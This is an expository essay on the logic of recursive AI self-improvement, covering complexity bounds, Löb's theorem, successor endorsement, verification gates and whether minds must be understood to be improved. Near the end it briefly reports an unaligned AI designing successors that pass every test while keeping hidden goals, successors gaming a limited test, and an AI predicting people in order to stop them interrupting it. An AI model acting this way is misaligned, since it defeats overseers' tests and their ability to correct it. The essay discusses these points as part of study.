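Yampolskiy reports Matt Mahoney's version of the argument, which concerns a series of programs that each write the next. The nth program's description can be at most about log n bits longer than the first's, because "the nth program in the series that starts with this one" is enough to identify it. A thousand generations add about 10 bits, and a million add about 20.

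In the earlier example, the designer has a description of a billion bits and its successor needs ten billion. A closed, deterministic designer could get the other nine billion only from K(t), so it would have to run for a number of steps that is about 2.7 billion digits long. In principle, it could do this by counting upwards in binary, which would write out every possible string, including the successor. But finding the successor among the other strings would take about as many bits as writing it down. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) draws the same distinction between a fixed program that eventually lists everything, which the theorem allows, and one that selects a particular history with new information at each step, which the theorem rules out.

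Some people argue that a closed system cannot make itself more intelligent, because a more intelligent system must be more complex and a closed system cannot become more complex. Yampolskiy accepts the first premise in passing when he calls inventing "a more capable and so a more complex system" the fundamental open problem in the field.

### Description length is not ability

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but rejects that first step. He imagines a short program that simulates 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete and prints out the winner. The winner may be far more intricate and capable than anything in the first generation, but its description length is no greater than the program's, because "the winner of this tournament" describes it completely.

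Suppose that a program of 40,000 bits, or about 5,000 characters, contains the rules of a board game and a method for improving players. Each player is a table of a million bits that determines its moves, and the first table is all zeros. In each round the program changes a few bits according to a fixed formula, plays the new table against the old one in a thousand games, and keeps whichever wins more. After a billion rounds, the surviving table might beat the first in nearly every game. It would look like gibberish, but it could be described in little more than 40,030 bits, with 40,000 for the program and 30 for the number of rounds.

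Another table, filled with a million coin tosses, would almost certainly have a description length close to a million bits, about 25 times the winner's, and would probably play terribly. The winner gained its ability from computation, which description length does not measure. A program that has just started and the result of running it for a year have the same description length, give or take a few bits, although only the result can help someone win a game today.

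A more technical argument for the bar uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it in every case. A program can solve it for all programs up to some length, but that length is at most its own description length plus a constant, so description length seems to limit ability. Yudkowsky replies that a solver for long programs must have a long description, but lengthening a program's description, for example by adding random bits, doesn't make it a better solver.

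Of all the programs up to 1,000 bits long that eventually stop, one runs the longest. Anyone who had that program could count its steps, then run any other program of up to 1,000 bits for the same number of steps. If the other program hadn't stopped by then, it never would. So the right 1,000 bits are enough to solve the halting problem for every program up to that length. But no general method can find that program or confirm that it is the right one, and running it would take too long for any physical computer. A mind without this ability could still be vastly better than people at designing machines.

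Sceptics could switch to a measure that doesn't count noise as complexity. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues consider three, all of which give random strings low scores. One, sophistication, roughly counts only the structured part of a description. Another is a variant of logical depth, which reflects how much computation it takes to produce an object from a short description. A closed system can reach states that score high, but they prove that if its complexity keeps growing without large drops, some questions about its behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them all. This limits prediction but doesn't prohibit growth, and they describe a system, first proposed by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, that grows in this way. Their result also concerns growth that never ends, whereas a singularity might need only a few steps.

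### What data from outside adds

The bound doesn't apply to a system that receives data, or even to one with a source of true randomness. If the board-game program used coin tosses instead of the fixed formula to generate variety, the games would still select the winners, but those winners could have much longer descriptions.

A system can learn which of many possible worlds it is in from observations, but not from coin tosses or private calculation. Yudkowsky says that looking at the stars is a good way to find out where you are, but won't teach you any mathematics you couldn't have worked out with your eyes closed. A closed system with unlimited memory could list every message it might ever receive, along with its reaction to each.

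Unlimited memory is a large assumption. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible messages of 1,000 bits, far too many for any computer to list, and a system that receives one of them doesn't have to search for it. If the message contains a proof, the system can check it in far less time than it might have taken to find it. Outside data can therefore speed up even mathematics, where in principle it isn't necessary. It matters more to a machine designer, because thought alone can't show whether a particular batch of chips has a defect.

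Data can also reveal a system's errors. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that theorems about information set an upper limit but don't show how to improve a system. Improvement requires a process that proposes changes and a test that does more than check whether the system can reproduce its current output. The board-game program has such a test because the rules determine who wins, and mathematics has proof checking. A system designing a drug or a chip eventually has to try it out.

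Real AI systems are not closed. Trained neural networks, for instance, get much of their description length from their training data. An internet connection of a billion bits a second could deliver the nine billion bits that the successor lacked, a little over a gigabyte, in nine seconds. The designer would then have to work out which of those bits were worth using.

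## Can a mind know that a more intelligent successor is sound?

A designer that has built a successor must still decide whether to trust it. Logicians call a reasoner sound if everything it proves is true. An unsound successor could be faster and more inventive than its designer and still reach false conclusions. The strongest formal argument against the chain comes from *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019), which proves that if agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B is truthful, then A ranks strictly above B on a certain scale of intelligence. If designers always knew both things about their successors, every successor would rank below its designer on that scale.

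### Ordinals as a measure of intelligence

The scale uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinals ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on come after all the whole numbers. Alexander introduces ordinals through small programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
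|---|---|---|
| `End` | Nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | The program for 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that starts with `End` and keeps wrapping the last program in another `Print` | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| A program that prints only that loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| A loop that starts with the program for ω and keeps wrapping | The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on | ω·2 |

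Starting the loop again from ω·2 gives ω·3, then ω·4. Someone who spots this pattern can write one program that prints all of these in turn, and that program stands for ω². Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes more intelligence than the ones before it.

Not every program stands for an ordinal. A quine, for example, prints itself, so its ordinal would have to be greater than itself. Recognising which programs qualify is the hard part, and no program can print exactly the ones that do. Alexander therefore defines an agent's level as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal represented by a program that the agent knows qualifies. An agent that recognises only the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on has level ω. If it also recognises the first loop, which stands for ω, it has level ω + 1.

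These agents are heavily idealised. They know every logical consequence of what they know, everything they know is true, and they have forever to list facts in an empty room. They are also mechanical, meaning that some program could produce the same list.

### Why endorsement leads downwards

In Alexander's terms, A "totally endorses" B if A knows that B is truthful and knows code that lists what B knows. A must then outrank B, and the proof takes four steps.

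1. From B's code, A works out a program Q that prints exactly the programs that B recognises as standing for ordinals.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything Q prints really does stand for an ordinal.
3. By the definition, Q stands for an ordinal too. It is the smallest one greater than all those that B recognises, which is B's level.
4. A now recognises Q, so A's level is higher than B's.

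For example, if B recognises only the finite programs, Q does the same thing as the first loop in the table. B has level ω, and A has level at least ω + 1.

A sequence of ordinals can increase forever, but it can decrease for only finitely many steps. Any step down from ω lands on a finite number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps. A step down from ω·2 might land on ω + 1,000, which allows at most 1,000 steps to ω and then another drop to a finite number. An endless series of agents, each totally endorsing the next, is therefore impossible. Ordinals appear only in the argument for this conclusion, so it holds even if they are a poor measure of intelligence.

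So no agent can totally endorse itself, which the logician William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985. A machine can know its own code exactly, or it can know that it is truthful and has some code, but it can't do both.

The theorem still allows endless improvement below a fixed designer. Alexander imagines a master agent that forever designs better and better agents, all below itself. This is possible on the ordinal scale because levels 1, 2, 3 and so on can rise forever below a master at level ω, whereas on a scale of whole numbers, a series that gained at least one point each time would eventually pass any fixed level.

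### Does a designer know that its successor is truthful?

To apply the theorem to an intelligence explosion, Alexander assumes that a machine knows the code of any successor it designs and knows that the successor's mathematics is truthful. He cites Gödel's remark that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creatures, because they have only the properties it gave them. But a creator can know a program's code without knowing everything that follows from it. Someone who writes ten lines of code to search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture knows every line, but may not know whether the program will ever find one.

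The assumption about code is fairly safe when the successor is built, because a designer can keep a copy of whatever it builds, even if that includes billions of trained numbers in a neural network. Afterwards the successor may learn things that were not in its code. Alexander replies that at any given moment it has made only finitely many observations, so someone could tell the designer about all of them. But then, under the theorem, the successor ranks below a designer that has been told about them. The designer that built the successor, without those observations, might rank below it.

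The assumption about truthfulness is much weaker. Alexander reasons that a designer who wants a highly intelligent successor should make sure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can do this without knowing that it has. Knowledge in this model must be infallible and cover every statement the successor would ever accept, so ten thousand correct answers in a row would not be enough. Human teachers have never had such a guarantee about the students who went on to surpass them.

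Alexander thinks his results show only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, and he suggests a way around them. Two machines could each write part of a successor's code and keep that part secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, so neither could totally endorse the successor, which might then outrank them both. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can reproduce forever without sex.

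The secrecy gets around the theorem only for each designer taken separately. If the two machines pooled their knowledge, and it included the successor's truthfulness, they would together form an agent that outranked the successor. A single designer can also get around the theorem, without any secrecy, if it knows all the code but can't prove that the successor is truthful, which is probably the normal situation.

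### Offspring that prove more than their parents

In 1964, the logician John Myhill showed in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* that a machine can build a successor able to prove more than the machine itself can, and that each successor can do the same, without end. One version of the construction needs only a little logic.

Let T be the usual axioms for arithmetic with whole numbers, and let machine M₀ print everything that follows from T. The claim that T is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove this sentence unless T is inconsistent. M₀ can still write the sentence down and build M₁, a copy of itself with that sentence as an extra axiom. M₁ proves everything that M₀ proves, and at least one thing that M₀ can't. M₁ then builds M₂ by adding the axiom that its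 own, longer list of axioms is consistent, and so on.

Each step is a mechanical edit, so M₀ doesn't have to contain its successor M₁ or foresee what M₁ will prove. The machines' descriptions hardly get longer from one step to the next, as is true of any series of programs in which each writes the next.

M₀ cannot prove that M₁ is sound, though. M₁ asserts that T is consistent, so a proof in T that M₁ is sound would also prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove this if it is consistent. Every machine in the series is sound if T is, but M₀ has to assume their soundness without proof.

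The trust matters because the same edit can ruin a machine that starts from bad axioms. Suppose M₀ begins with ordinary arithmetic plus the false sentence "ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent". No contradiction follows, because ordinary arithmetic can't refute the extra sentence. But M₀ can prove that its own axioms are inconsistent, since they include those of ordinary arithmetic. When it adds "these axioms are consistent" to make M₁, it creates a contradiction, from which M₁ can prove anything.

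The statement that T is consistent is about numbers, so adding it need not raise a machine's level on Alexander's scale, but a similar addition does. The designer uses a copy of its own code, which Kleene's theorem makes available, to write a program that prints every program the designer recognises as standing for an ordinal. It then gives its successor the axiom that this program stands for an ordinal. If the designer is truthful, the axiom is true, and the successor has a higher level than the designer. The designer can't know the axiom itself, because knowing it would put the designer above its own level. A machine can therefore build something more intelligent than itself by the measure Alexander uses to argue for a limit.

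Both gains are narrow. Mathematicians rarely need to assume that their axioms are consistent, and a machine that can prove one more consistency statement may be no better at anything else. Myhill's result shows that offspring need not be weaker than their parents, but it gives no reason to expect rapid progress.

In 2012 the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord offered a different impossibility argument in *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle*. An ordinary computer cannot, just by computing, produce a machine that does what no ordinary computer can do, such as solve the halting problem in every case. If a superhuman machine needed such powers, no series of ordinary computers could lead to one. The premise that it would need them is weak, because a machine can be a far better designer than any person without solving the halting problem.

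### Löb's theorem

A cautious machine would naturally demand proof that its successor is sound before handing over control. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves building agents much like itself, with the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to build such agents fails, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

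It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic to discuss its own proofs, and let φ be any sentence. Löb's theorem is that

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. For example, if T could prove that it would never wrongly prove 0 = 1, then it would also prove 0 = 1.

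Suppose an agent acts only when T proves the action safe, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. The agent can't check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because it would have to do all the successor's thinking. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. If the successor also uses T, then T has to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ that says an action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

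The same problem arises with a stronger successor. Suppose its theory, T′, proves everything T proves and more, and T can establish this. If T could guarantee all the proofs of T′, it would also guarantee its own proofs. The agent can therefore approve only a successor that uses a weaker theory.

A chain in which each agent can approve only a weaker successor eventually ends. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and continue up to T₁₀₀. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations, the last agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor that knows ordinary arithmetic. Each generation loses one of these assumptions, much as the ordinal gets smaller with each endorsement in Alexander's series.

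*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this to a machine that wants to rewrite its own source code to become more intelligent. Before the rewrite, the machine would want to be sure that anything it proved afterwards would be true, but it can't establish this even about its present reasoning. One response is to forbid it from rewriting certain parts of its code. The paper also reports two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that avoid the steady loss of strength. Each gives an endless series of agents in which every agent can provably justify switching on the next, and no agent's power of deduction falls below a level set at the start. Alexander's theorem implies that these agents cannot totally endorse one another, so the justification must guarantee less than full truthfulness.

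The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. When these logics include sentences that refer to themselves, the usual assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to a contradiction through Löb's theorem. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction.

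### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Ultimate Cognition a la Godel* describes Gödel machines, programs that search for proofs about themselves and can rewrite any part of their own code. A Gödel machine starts with a complete description of its own program, along with axioms about its hardware, surroundings and goal. It makes a change only after it finds a proof that the change will serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

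The Gödel machine can contain a complete description of itself, as a quine does, so it meets even the sceptic's strict demand for a self-model. But it must reject every improvement whose value it can't prove, and for most useful changes, such as a new way of guessing which experiments are worth running, a proof may not exist or may take far too long to find. Löb's theorem makes it especially hard for the machine to justify replacing its axioms with stronger ones, because it can't complete any proof that relies on the new axioms being sound.

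### Trust without prediction

People often trust systems whose behaviour they can't foresee. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. This gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and would be good at it.

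*New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares generalise this kind of reasoning. If a machine could predict in detail what a more intelligent successor would do, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after Vinge. A self-improving agent therefore has to reason about its successors abstractly, establishing that they will pursue the right goal competently without predicting their specific actions. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection.

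This weakens the intuition behind the chain claim, because a designer can know something important about a larger mind without modelling everything it will do. It does not remove the Löbian obstacle, which concerns the general guarantee. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the best expected result, does not help here. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the theory treats an agent as already knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot represent a successor that differs only in having thought further. Fallenstein and Soares instead study agents that rely on formal proof, though they doubt that real agents would base all their behaviour on it.

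Loosening the demand for proof causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure a button eventually gets pressed. Today it considers leaving the job to tomorrow's version of itself. That version will only do things that ensure the button gets pressed, so waiting seems safe. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, so every version has a justification for waiting and the button never gets pressed.

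An agent can thus fail by trusting its successors too little or too much. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that the known solutions deal with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but are still unsatisfactory. *Embedded Agency* adds that the results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any option that meets a fixed standard. An agent that always looks for the best option, as a self-improving designer presumably would, is harder to handle.

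Later work has made the trade-offs clearer. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built the principle "if this is provable, then it is true" into an existing proof-checking program, but they had to assume a large cardinal, an infinity so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. A stronger assumption is used to justify a weaker system, as in the series from T₁₀₀ down to T₀. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* drops the requirement of certainty. It proposes a self-improving system that needs only approximate trust in its successor over a limited period, but that isn't guaranteed to find the best possible improvement.

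### Testing and checking

Working engineers put each proposed change through an automatic check, such as a set of tests, and accept it if it passes. They rarely ask for a proof that the whole system is sound. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such automatic checks. No fully general check can always reach a decision while never accepting a change that isn't an improvement and never rejecting one that is.

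The proof constructs a candidate that the gate must misjudge. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and that the current program scores 0. The candidate contains the gate's code and its own, and runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0 and is no better than the current program, but if the gate rejects it, it outputs 1 and is an improvement. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, even if it may be wrong a third of the time, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses and add up the results. Asking the gate only to pick some improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, since whoever writes the list can use the same trick.

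The theorem rules out only a gate that makes neither kind of mistake, so a series of successors can still progress through a gate that makes one kind. A gate that requires a proof will miss many improvements, but everything it accepts will be sound if its axioms are. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can have both guarantees if it considers a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time, but the guarantees then apply only to the score on that limited test. The paper constructs a series of changes that each raise this score and lower the true score. For example, if each successor learns to answer one more of the 100 questions on a test and forgets how to answer two questions that are not on it, then after 100 generations the system will have a perfect test score but will have lost 200 other answers.

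A more hopeful approach separates the machine that proposes a change from the program that checks it. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) requires every change to a self-modifying system to come with a proof, which a small, trusted program then checks. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, the proposer can be an untrusted language model that is far more capable than the checker. Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which can change its own rules. The checker accepts a new rule under which the expression `(2 3 4)` means 2 × 3 × 4, because a proof shows that everything that worked before still works (for example, `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3). It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

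A small mind can therefore verify particular properties of a larger one. The checker in this example does not establish that the new system reasons well in general, and someone has to state the required property precisely before anyone can prove it. Löb's theorem matters again if the system tries to replace the checker. Amin allows this only if another checker one level up approves, so the top checker always has to be taken on trust.

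### Building without vouching

The theorems of Alexander and Löb limit what a designer can justifiably believe about its successor, not what it can build. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) draws the same distinction for self-reproducing machines. Watching a machine can confirm that it has made a thousand copies, but no finite amount of watching can show that there is no limit to how many it will make. The paper therefore also measures the length of the shortest proof that the machinery works. If there is no proof, the paper treats this length as infinite, but the machine can still reproduce perfectly well.

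Machines could go on building more intelligent successors even if none could prove that its successor was sound. Sceptics are therefore probably wrong to cite these theorems against a singularity. The lack of proof would make the process more dangerous, but not less likely. Competition would add to the danger, because a developer that waited for proof would fall behind one that relied on tests.

Small doubts add up over a series of successors. If each has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chances are independent, then the chance that all of them are sound is about 90% for ten successors and only about 37% for a hundred. This calculation may overstate the risk from honest mistakes, since a later system might find and correct an earlier one's error.

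*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. Such a system would have a reason to design successors that pass every test while keeping its goals, and those successors would have the same reason. People could not rely on a later system to repair the damage, because that system would be corrupted too. They could reduce the risk by keeping a checker outside the series that no member can modify, though it would protect only the properties they had defined.

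## Must a mind be understood before it can be improved?

A designer that gives up on proving its successor sound still has to decide what to change. The first premise of the chain claim, that improving a mind requires understanding it, is about this decision. If a strong form of this premise is true, machines might one day be able to copy and run themselves without knowing how to improve themselves.

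### The case for understanding first

According to a well-known saying, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. In *Modern Adage*, O'Toole (2016) traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist. Other writers credit the biologist Lyall Watson, but the earliest such attribution O'Toole found is from 1980.

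The saying depends on an unsupported assumption that a brain's complexity always exceeds its power to understand. Neuroscientists know far more about the brain than anyone did in 1938. Their own brains have not become more complicated since then, but they have better instruments, more books and more colleagues. Pugh may still be right that one person cannot keep a whole brain in mind at once.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo made a similar claim in a blog post against the singularity, writing that information theory makes it impossible for one human mind to fully understand even one other. He gave no derivation, but one follows from the counting argument if "fully" means keeping track of every possible state. Engineers improve laptops every year, though nobody fully understands a laptop by that standard.

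The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offers better evidence in the New Yorker essay *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all of them but still can't completely explain how the worm behaves. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Chiang suspects that people will need most of them just to understand the worm. He considers this a bad sign for our chances of understanding ourselves.

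Chiang also considers whether a mind might have "intelligence knobs", settings that someone could find and turn up without knowing how the rest of the mind works. He doubts that anyone has many good candidates for them.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves thought that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and they expected that understanding to come slowly. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. They therefore rejected the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045.

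*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, identifies three routes to the software in Allen and Greaves's argument: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to be slow because they thought the complexity brake would affect AI research as much as neuroscience. AI Impacts points out that they didn't measure how fast knowledge was growing or how much more was needed. If little more was needed, the software could still arrive on time even if progress slowed at every step.

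Others replied that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that a scanner could record a brain in enough detail for a computer to run it, even if nobody knew how it worked. Allen and Greaves had partly anticipated this. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared brains to birds, arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies. Cannon saw no reason why scanners couldn't also record how the parts behave over time.

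The example of the worm suggests that copying a brain is harder than Cannon made it sound, since even a complete wiring map leaves a lot out. A perfect copy wouldn't be an improvement, but it would make experiments possible. Someone could run a thousand copies, change something different in each, and keep the one that did best without knowing why it did better.

### Four kinds of knowledge

People who say that improvement requires understanding may have any of four kinds of knowledge in mind.

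| Knowledge of | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every detail | The position and speed of each particle in a gas | Copying or simulating the system |
| General principles | The laws relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature | Predicting the effect of a change without a full simulation |
| The recipe | A genome, or the program that trains a neural network | Making another system, or a variant |
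| A test | An exam that the system takes before and after a change | Keeping changes that help and discarding the rest |

Pugh's saying and Szabo's claim are about knowing every detail. Allen and Greaves wanted general principles. Loosemore and Goertzel's prerequisite is that a machine understand its own design, which seems to mean knowing both the principles and the recipe for building it.

In a passage reproduced in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter distinguished understanding how brains work in general from understanding a single brain in every detail, especially one's own. He thought it reasonable to hope for the general kind, which people already have of car engines, and he saw nothing in Gödel's theorem to prevent it. A mechanic can fit a better fuel pump without knowing about each scratch inside the cylinders.

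But brains may not have principles as simple as the gas laws. The neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a few numbers can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past. Each neuron, by contrast, may be unlike any other, and its connections may reflect events as far back as the animal's birth.

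They illustrate the difference with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, despite centuries of instructional books. A mind that can play Go, recognise faces and hold a conversation is presumably even harder to summarise.

A mind can be improved by someone who has only some of the four kinds of knowledge. Dog breeders made dogs better at herding sheep long before anyone knew what a neuron was. They had a recipe they could vary, by choosing which dogs to mate, and a test, which was to watch the dogs at work. Knowing the principles would have saved them many generations of breeding.

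### Improving what nobody understands

Evolution produced human brains much as a breeder improves animals, but with no one choosing. Random variation produced changes, and natural selection kept those that helped survival and reproduction. This disproves the strongest form of the premise, that a mind can never be improved unless it is first understood. But evolution took billions of years, so it is poor evidence that improvement without understanding can be fast.

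Turing (1950) proposed a quicker version of evolution in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the billion or so digits of a program able to pass for a person in conversation, if they made no mistakes. Turing preferred to write a much simpler "child machine" and teach it. Experimenters would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

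Turing expected the method to work faster than evolution because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would fix it. Understanding speeds up the search in his scheme, but a partial understanding of one fault is enough. Turing also wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Schoolteachers also improve children's minds while rarely knowing which connections between neurons have changed.

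In a 2010 forum discussion, someone argued that a mind can't hold more information than it takes to specify that mind, and so has no room for a design of anything greater. One commenter gave three replies:

- An AI could understand and improve one small part of its design, then move on to another.
- It could build faster processors, for which it wouldn't need to understand its own program at all.
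- A million identical AIs could divide the work, much as people build aircraft carriers that no single person fully understands.

Another commenter thought the million AIs were unnecessary because one AI could simulate the whole group. That would take it much longer unless it had a million times the hardware.

The best reply in the discussion was that the answer depends on how strongly the parts of a mind interact. Ideas can support or suppress one another, so removing one may cause others that rely on it to fail. Suppose a mind has 100 parts and each could take ten forms. If the parts don't affect one another, 1,000 trials are enough to find the best form of each. If every part affects every other, there may be no better method than searching all 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

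Strong interactions between the parts of a mind are a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to build the best possible one. Someone who only wants a better mind can change one part and then test the whole, which will catch much of the damage the change does elsewhere. Fewer changes pass the test when interactions are strong, so progress is slower. How much slower has to be found by experiment, and the answer may differ between brains and software.

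Jilk raises a version of the problem for neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects others. Jilk argues that abruptly adding units, an obvious way to improve a network, will change its behaviour unpredictably, because nobody knows what weights the new units should start with.

Engineers can enlarge a neural network without disrupting it, and without knowing what any of its existing units do, by starting each new unit's outgoing weights at zero. The new unit then contributes nothing, whatever it computes, so the network behaves exactly as before. Training can gradually adjust those weights wherever doing so reduces the network's errors.

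### What a designer needs to read

Jilk proposes a different kind of requirement for an intelligence explosion, a human-like faculty for concepts and language. This faculty links words and a rich store of experience in both directions, through associations that vary in strength and depend on context. Someone who walks past a bank may think of the word "bank", then "mortgage", and then of the need to move money into an account.

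One reason Jilk gives for the requirement is that an AI needs to understand how people think to use what they have written. An AI with every equation of physics would find the speed of light in many of them, but to use them it would need to know what light is and recognise the instruments that measure it. Starting from scratch could be slow, since people needed about 100,000 years to reach the verge of building AI. Jilk's other reason is that an AI can't stop people from interrupting its work unless it can predict what they will try, which also requires understanding how they think.

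Neither reason requires a complete self-model. Jilk does expect such an AI to form a concept of itself, but as an abstraction whose details can change without the AI losing its sense of identity. In 2017, he thought no AI had the faculty. Language models now read manuals and research papers and use what they read to write working software, so access to human knowledge no longer looks like much of an obstacle.

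### How a network gets its weights

Language models are also the best available test of whether improvement requires understanding, because of how people make them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients that engineers choose: an architecture, which is the arrangement of units; a body of data; an objective, which measures how badly the network is doing; and a learning rule, which changes the weights to reduce that measure.

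A network with a single weight, *w*, can show how the rule works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The weight starts at 1, so the network answers 2, which is off by 4 and gives a squared error of 16. The program calculates the slope of the squared error with respect to *w*. Here the slope is −16, so a small increase in *w* reduces the squared error by about 16 times that increase. The program multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate, say 0.05, and moves *w* by that amount in the direction that reduces the error, from 1 to 1.8. The network now answers 3.6, and the squared error is 5.76. After ten such steps *w* is about 2.99, close to the right value of 3, though nobody typed that value in.

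For a network of any size, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

Here θₜ is the list of all the weights after *t* steps, L is the error, ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is the learning rate. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and its error is large when it gives the actual next word a low probability. The program works backwards through the network's layers to find the slope for every weight, changes all the weights slightly, and goes on to more text. After very many repetitions, the network can write essays and computer programs. Its billions of weights came from the data and the rule, and no engineer chose any of them individually.

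Turing saw that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing each word would be hit many times, once for every wrong guess. The error signal in deep learning is far more specific, since each example yields a separate correction for every weight. It also works when the parts interact strongly, because the program calculates each correction with all the other weights at their current values.

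Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand this code and teach it to students. The trained network has millions of weights, and anyone can read each one, run the network as often as they like and record everything that happens inside it. Yet nobody can use this to give a helpful explanation of how the network tells a cat from a dog.

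The makers of a trained network have every detail of it, the recipe that produced it and a way to test it, but they mostly lack general principles. Complete detail is the easiest kind of knowledge for an AI to get, since it only takes a large enough disk, yet this is the kind sceptics have in mind when they say that no mind can hold a complete model of itself. It is also of very little use on its own. Lillicrap and Kording ask the reader to imagine giving a trained network to someone with no idea how learning works. That person could use it for its original task and not much else, whereas someone with the recipe could change the data, the architecture or the objective and make something new.

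They suspect that no short account of the weights exists, because much of what a network learns is arbitrary. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts can't be derived from any principle, and people know of roughly 30,000 kinds of object. But an improver may not need to understand such facts one by one, just as a librarian can design a better catalogue without having read every book.

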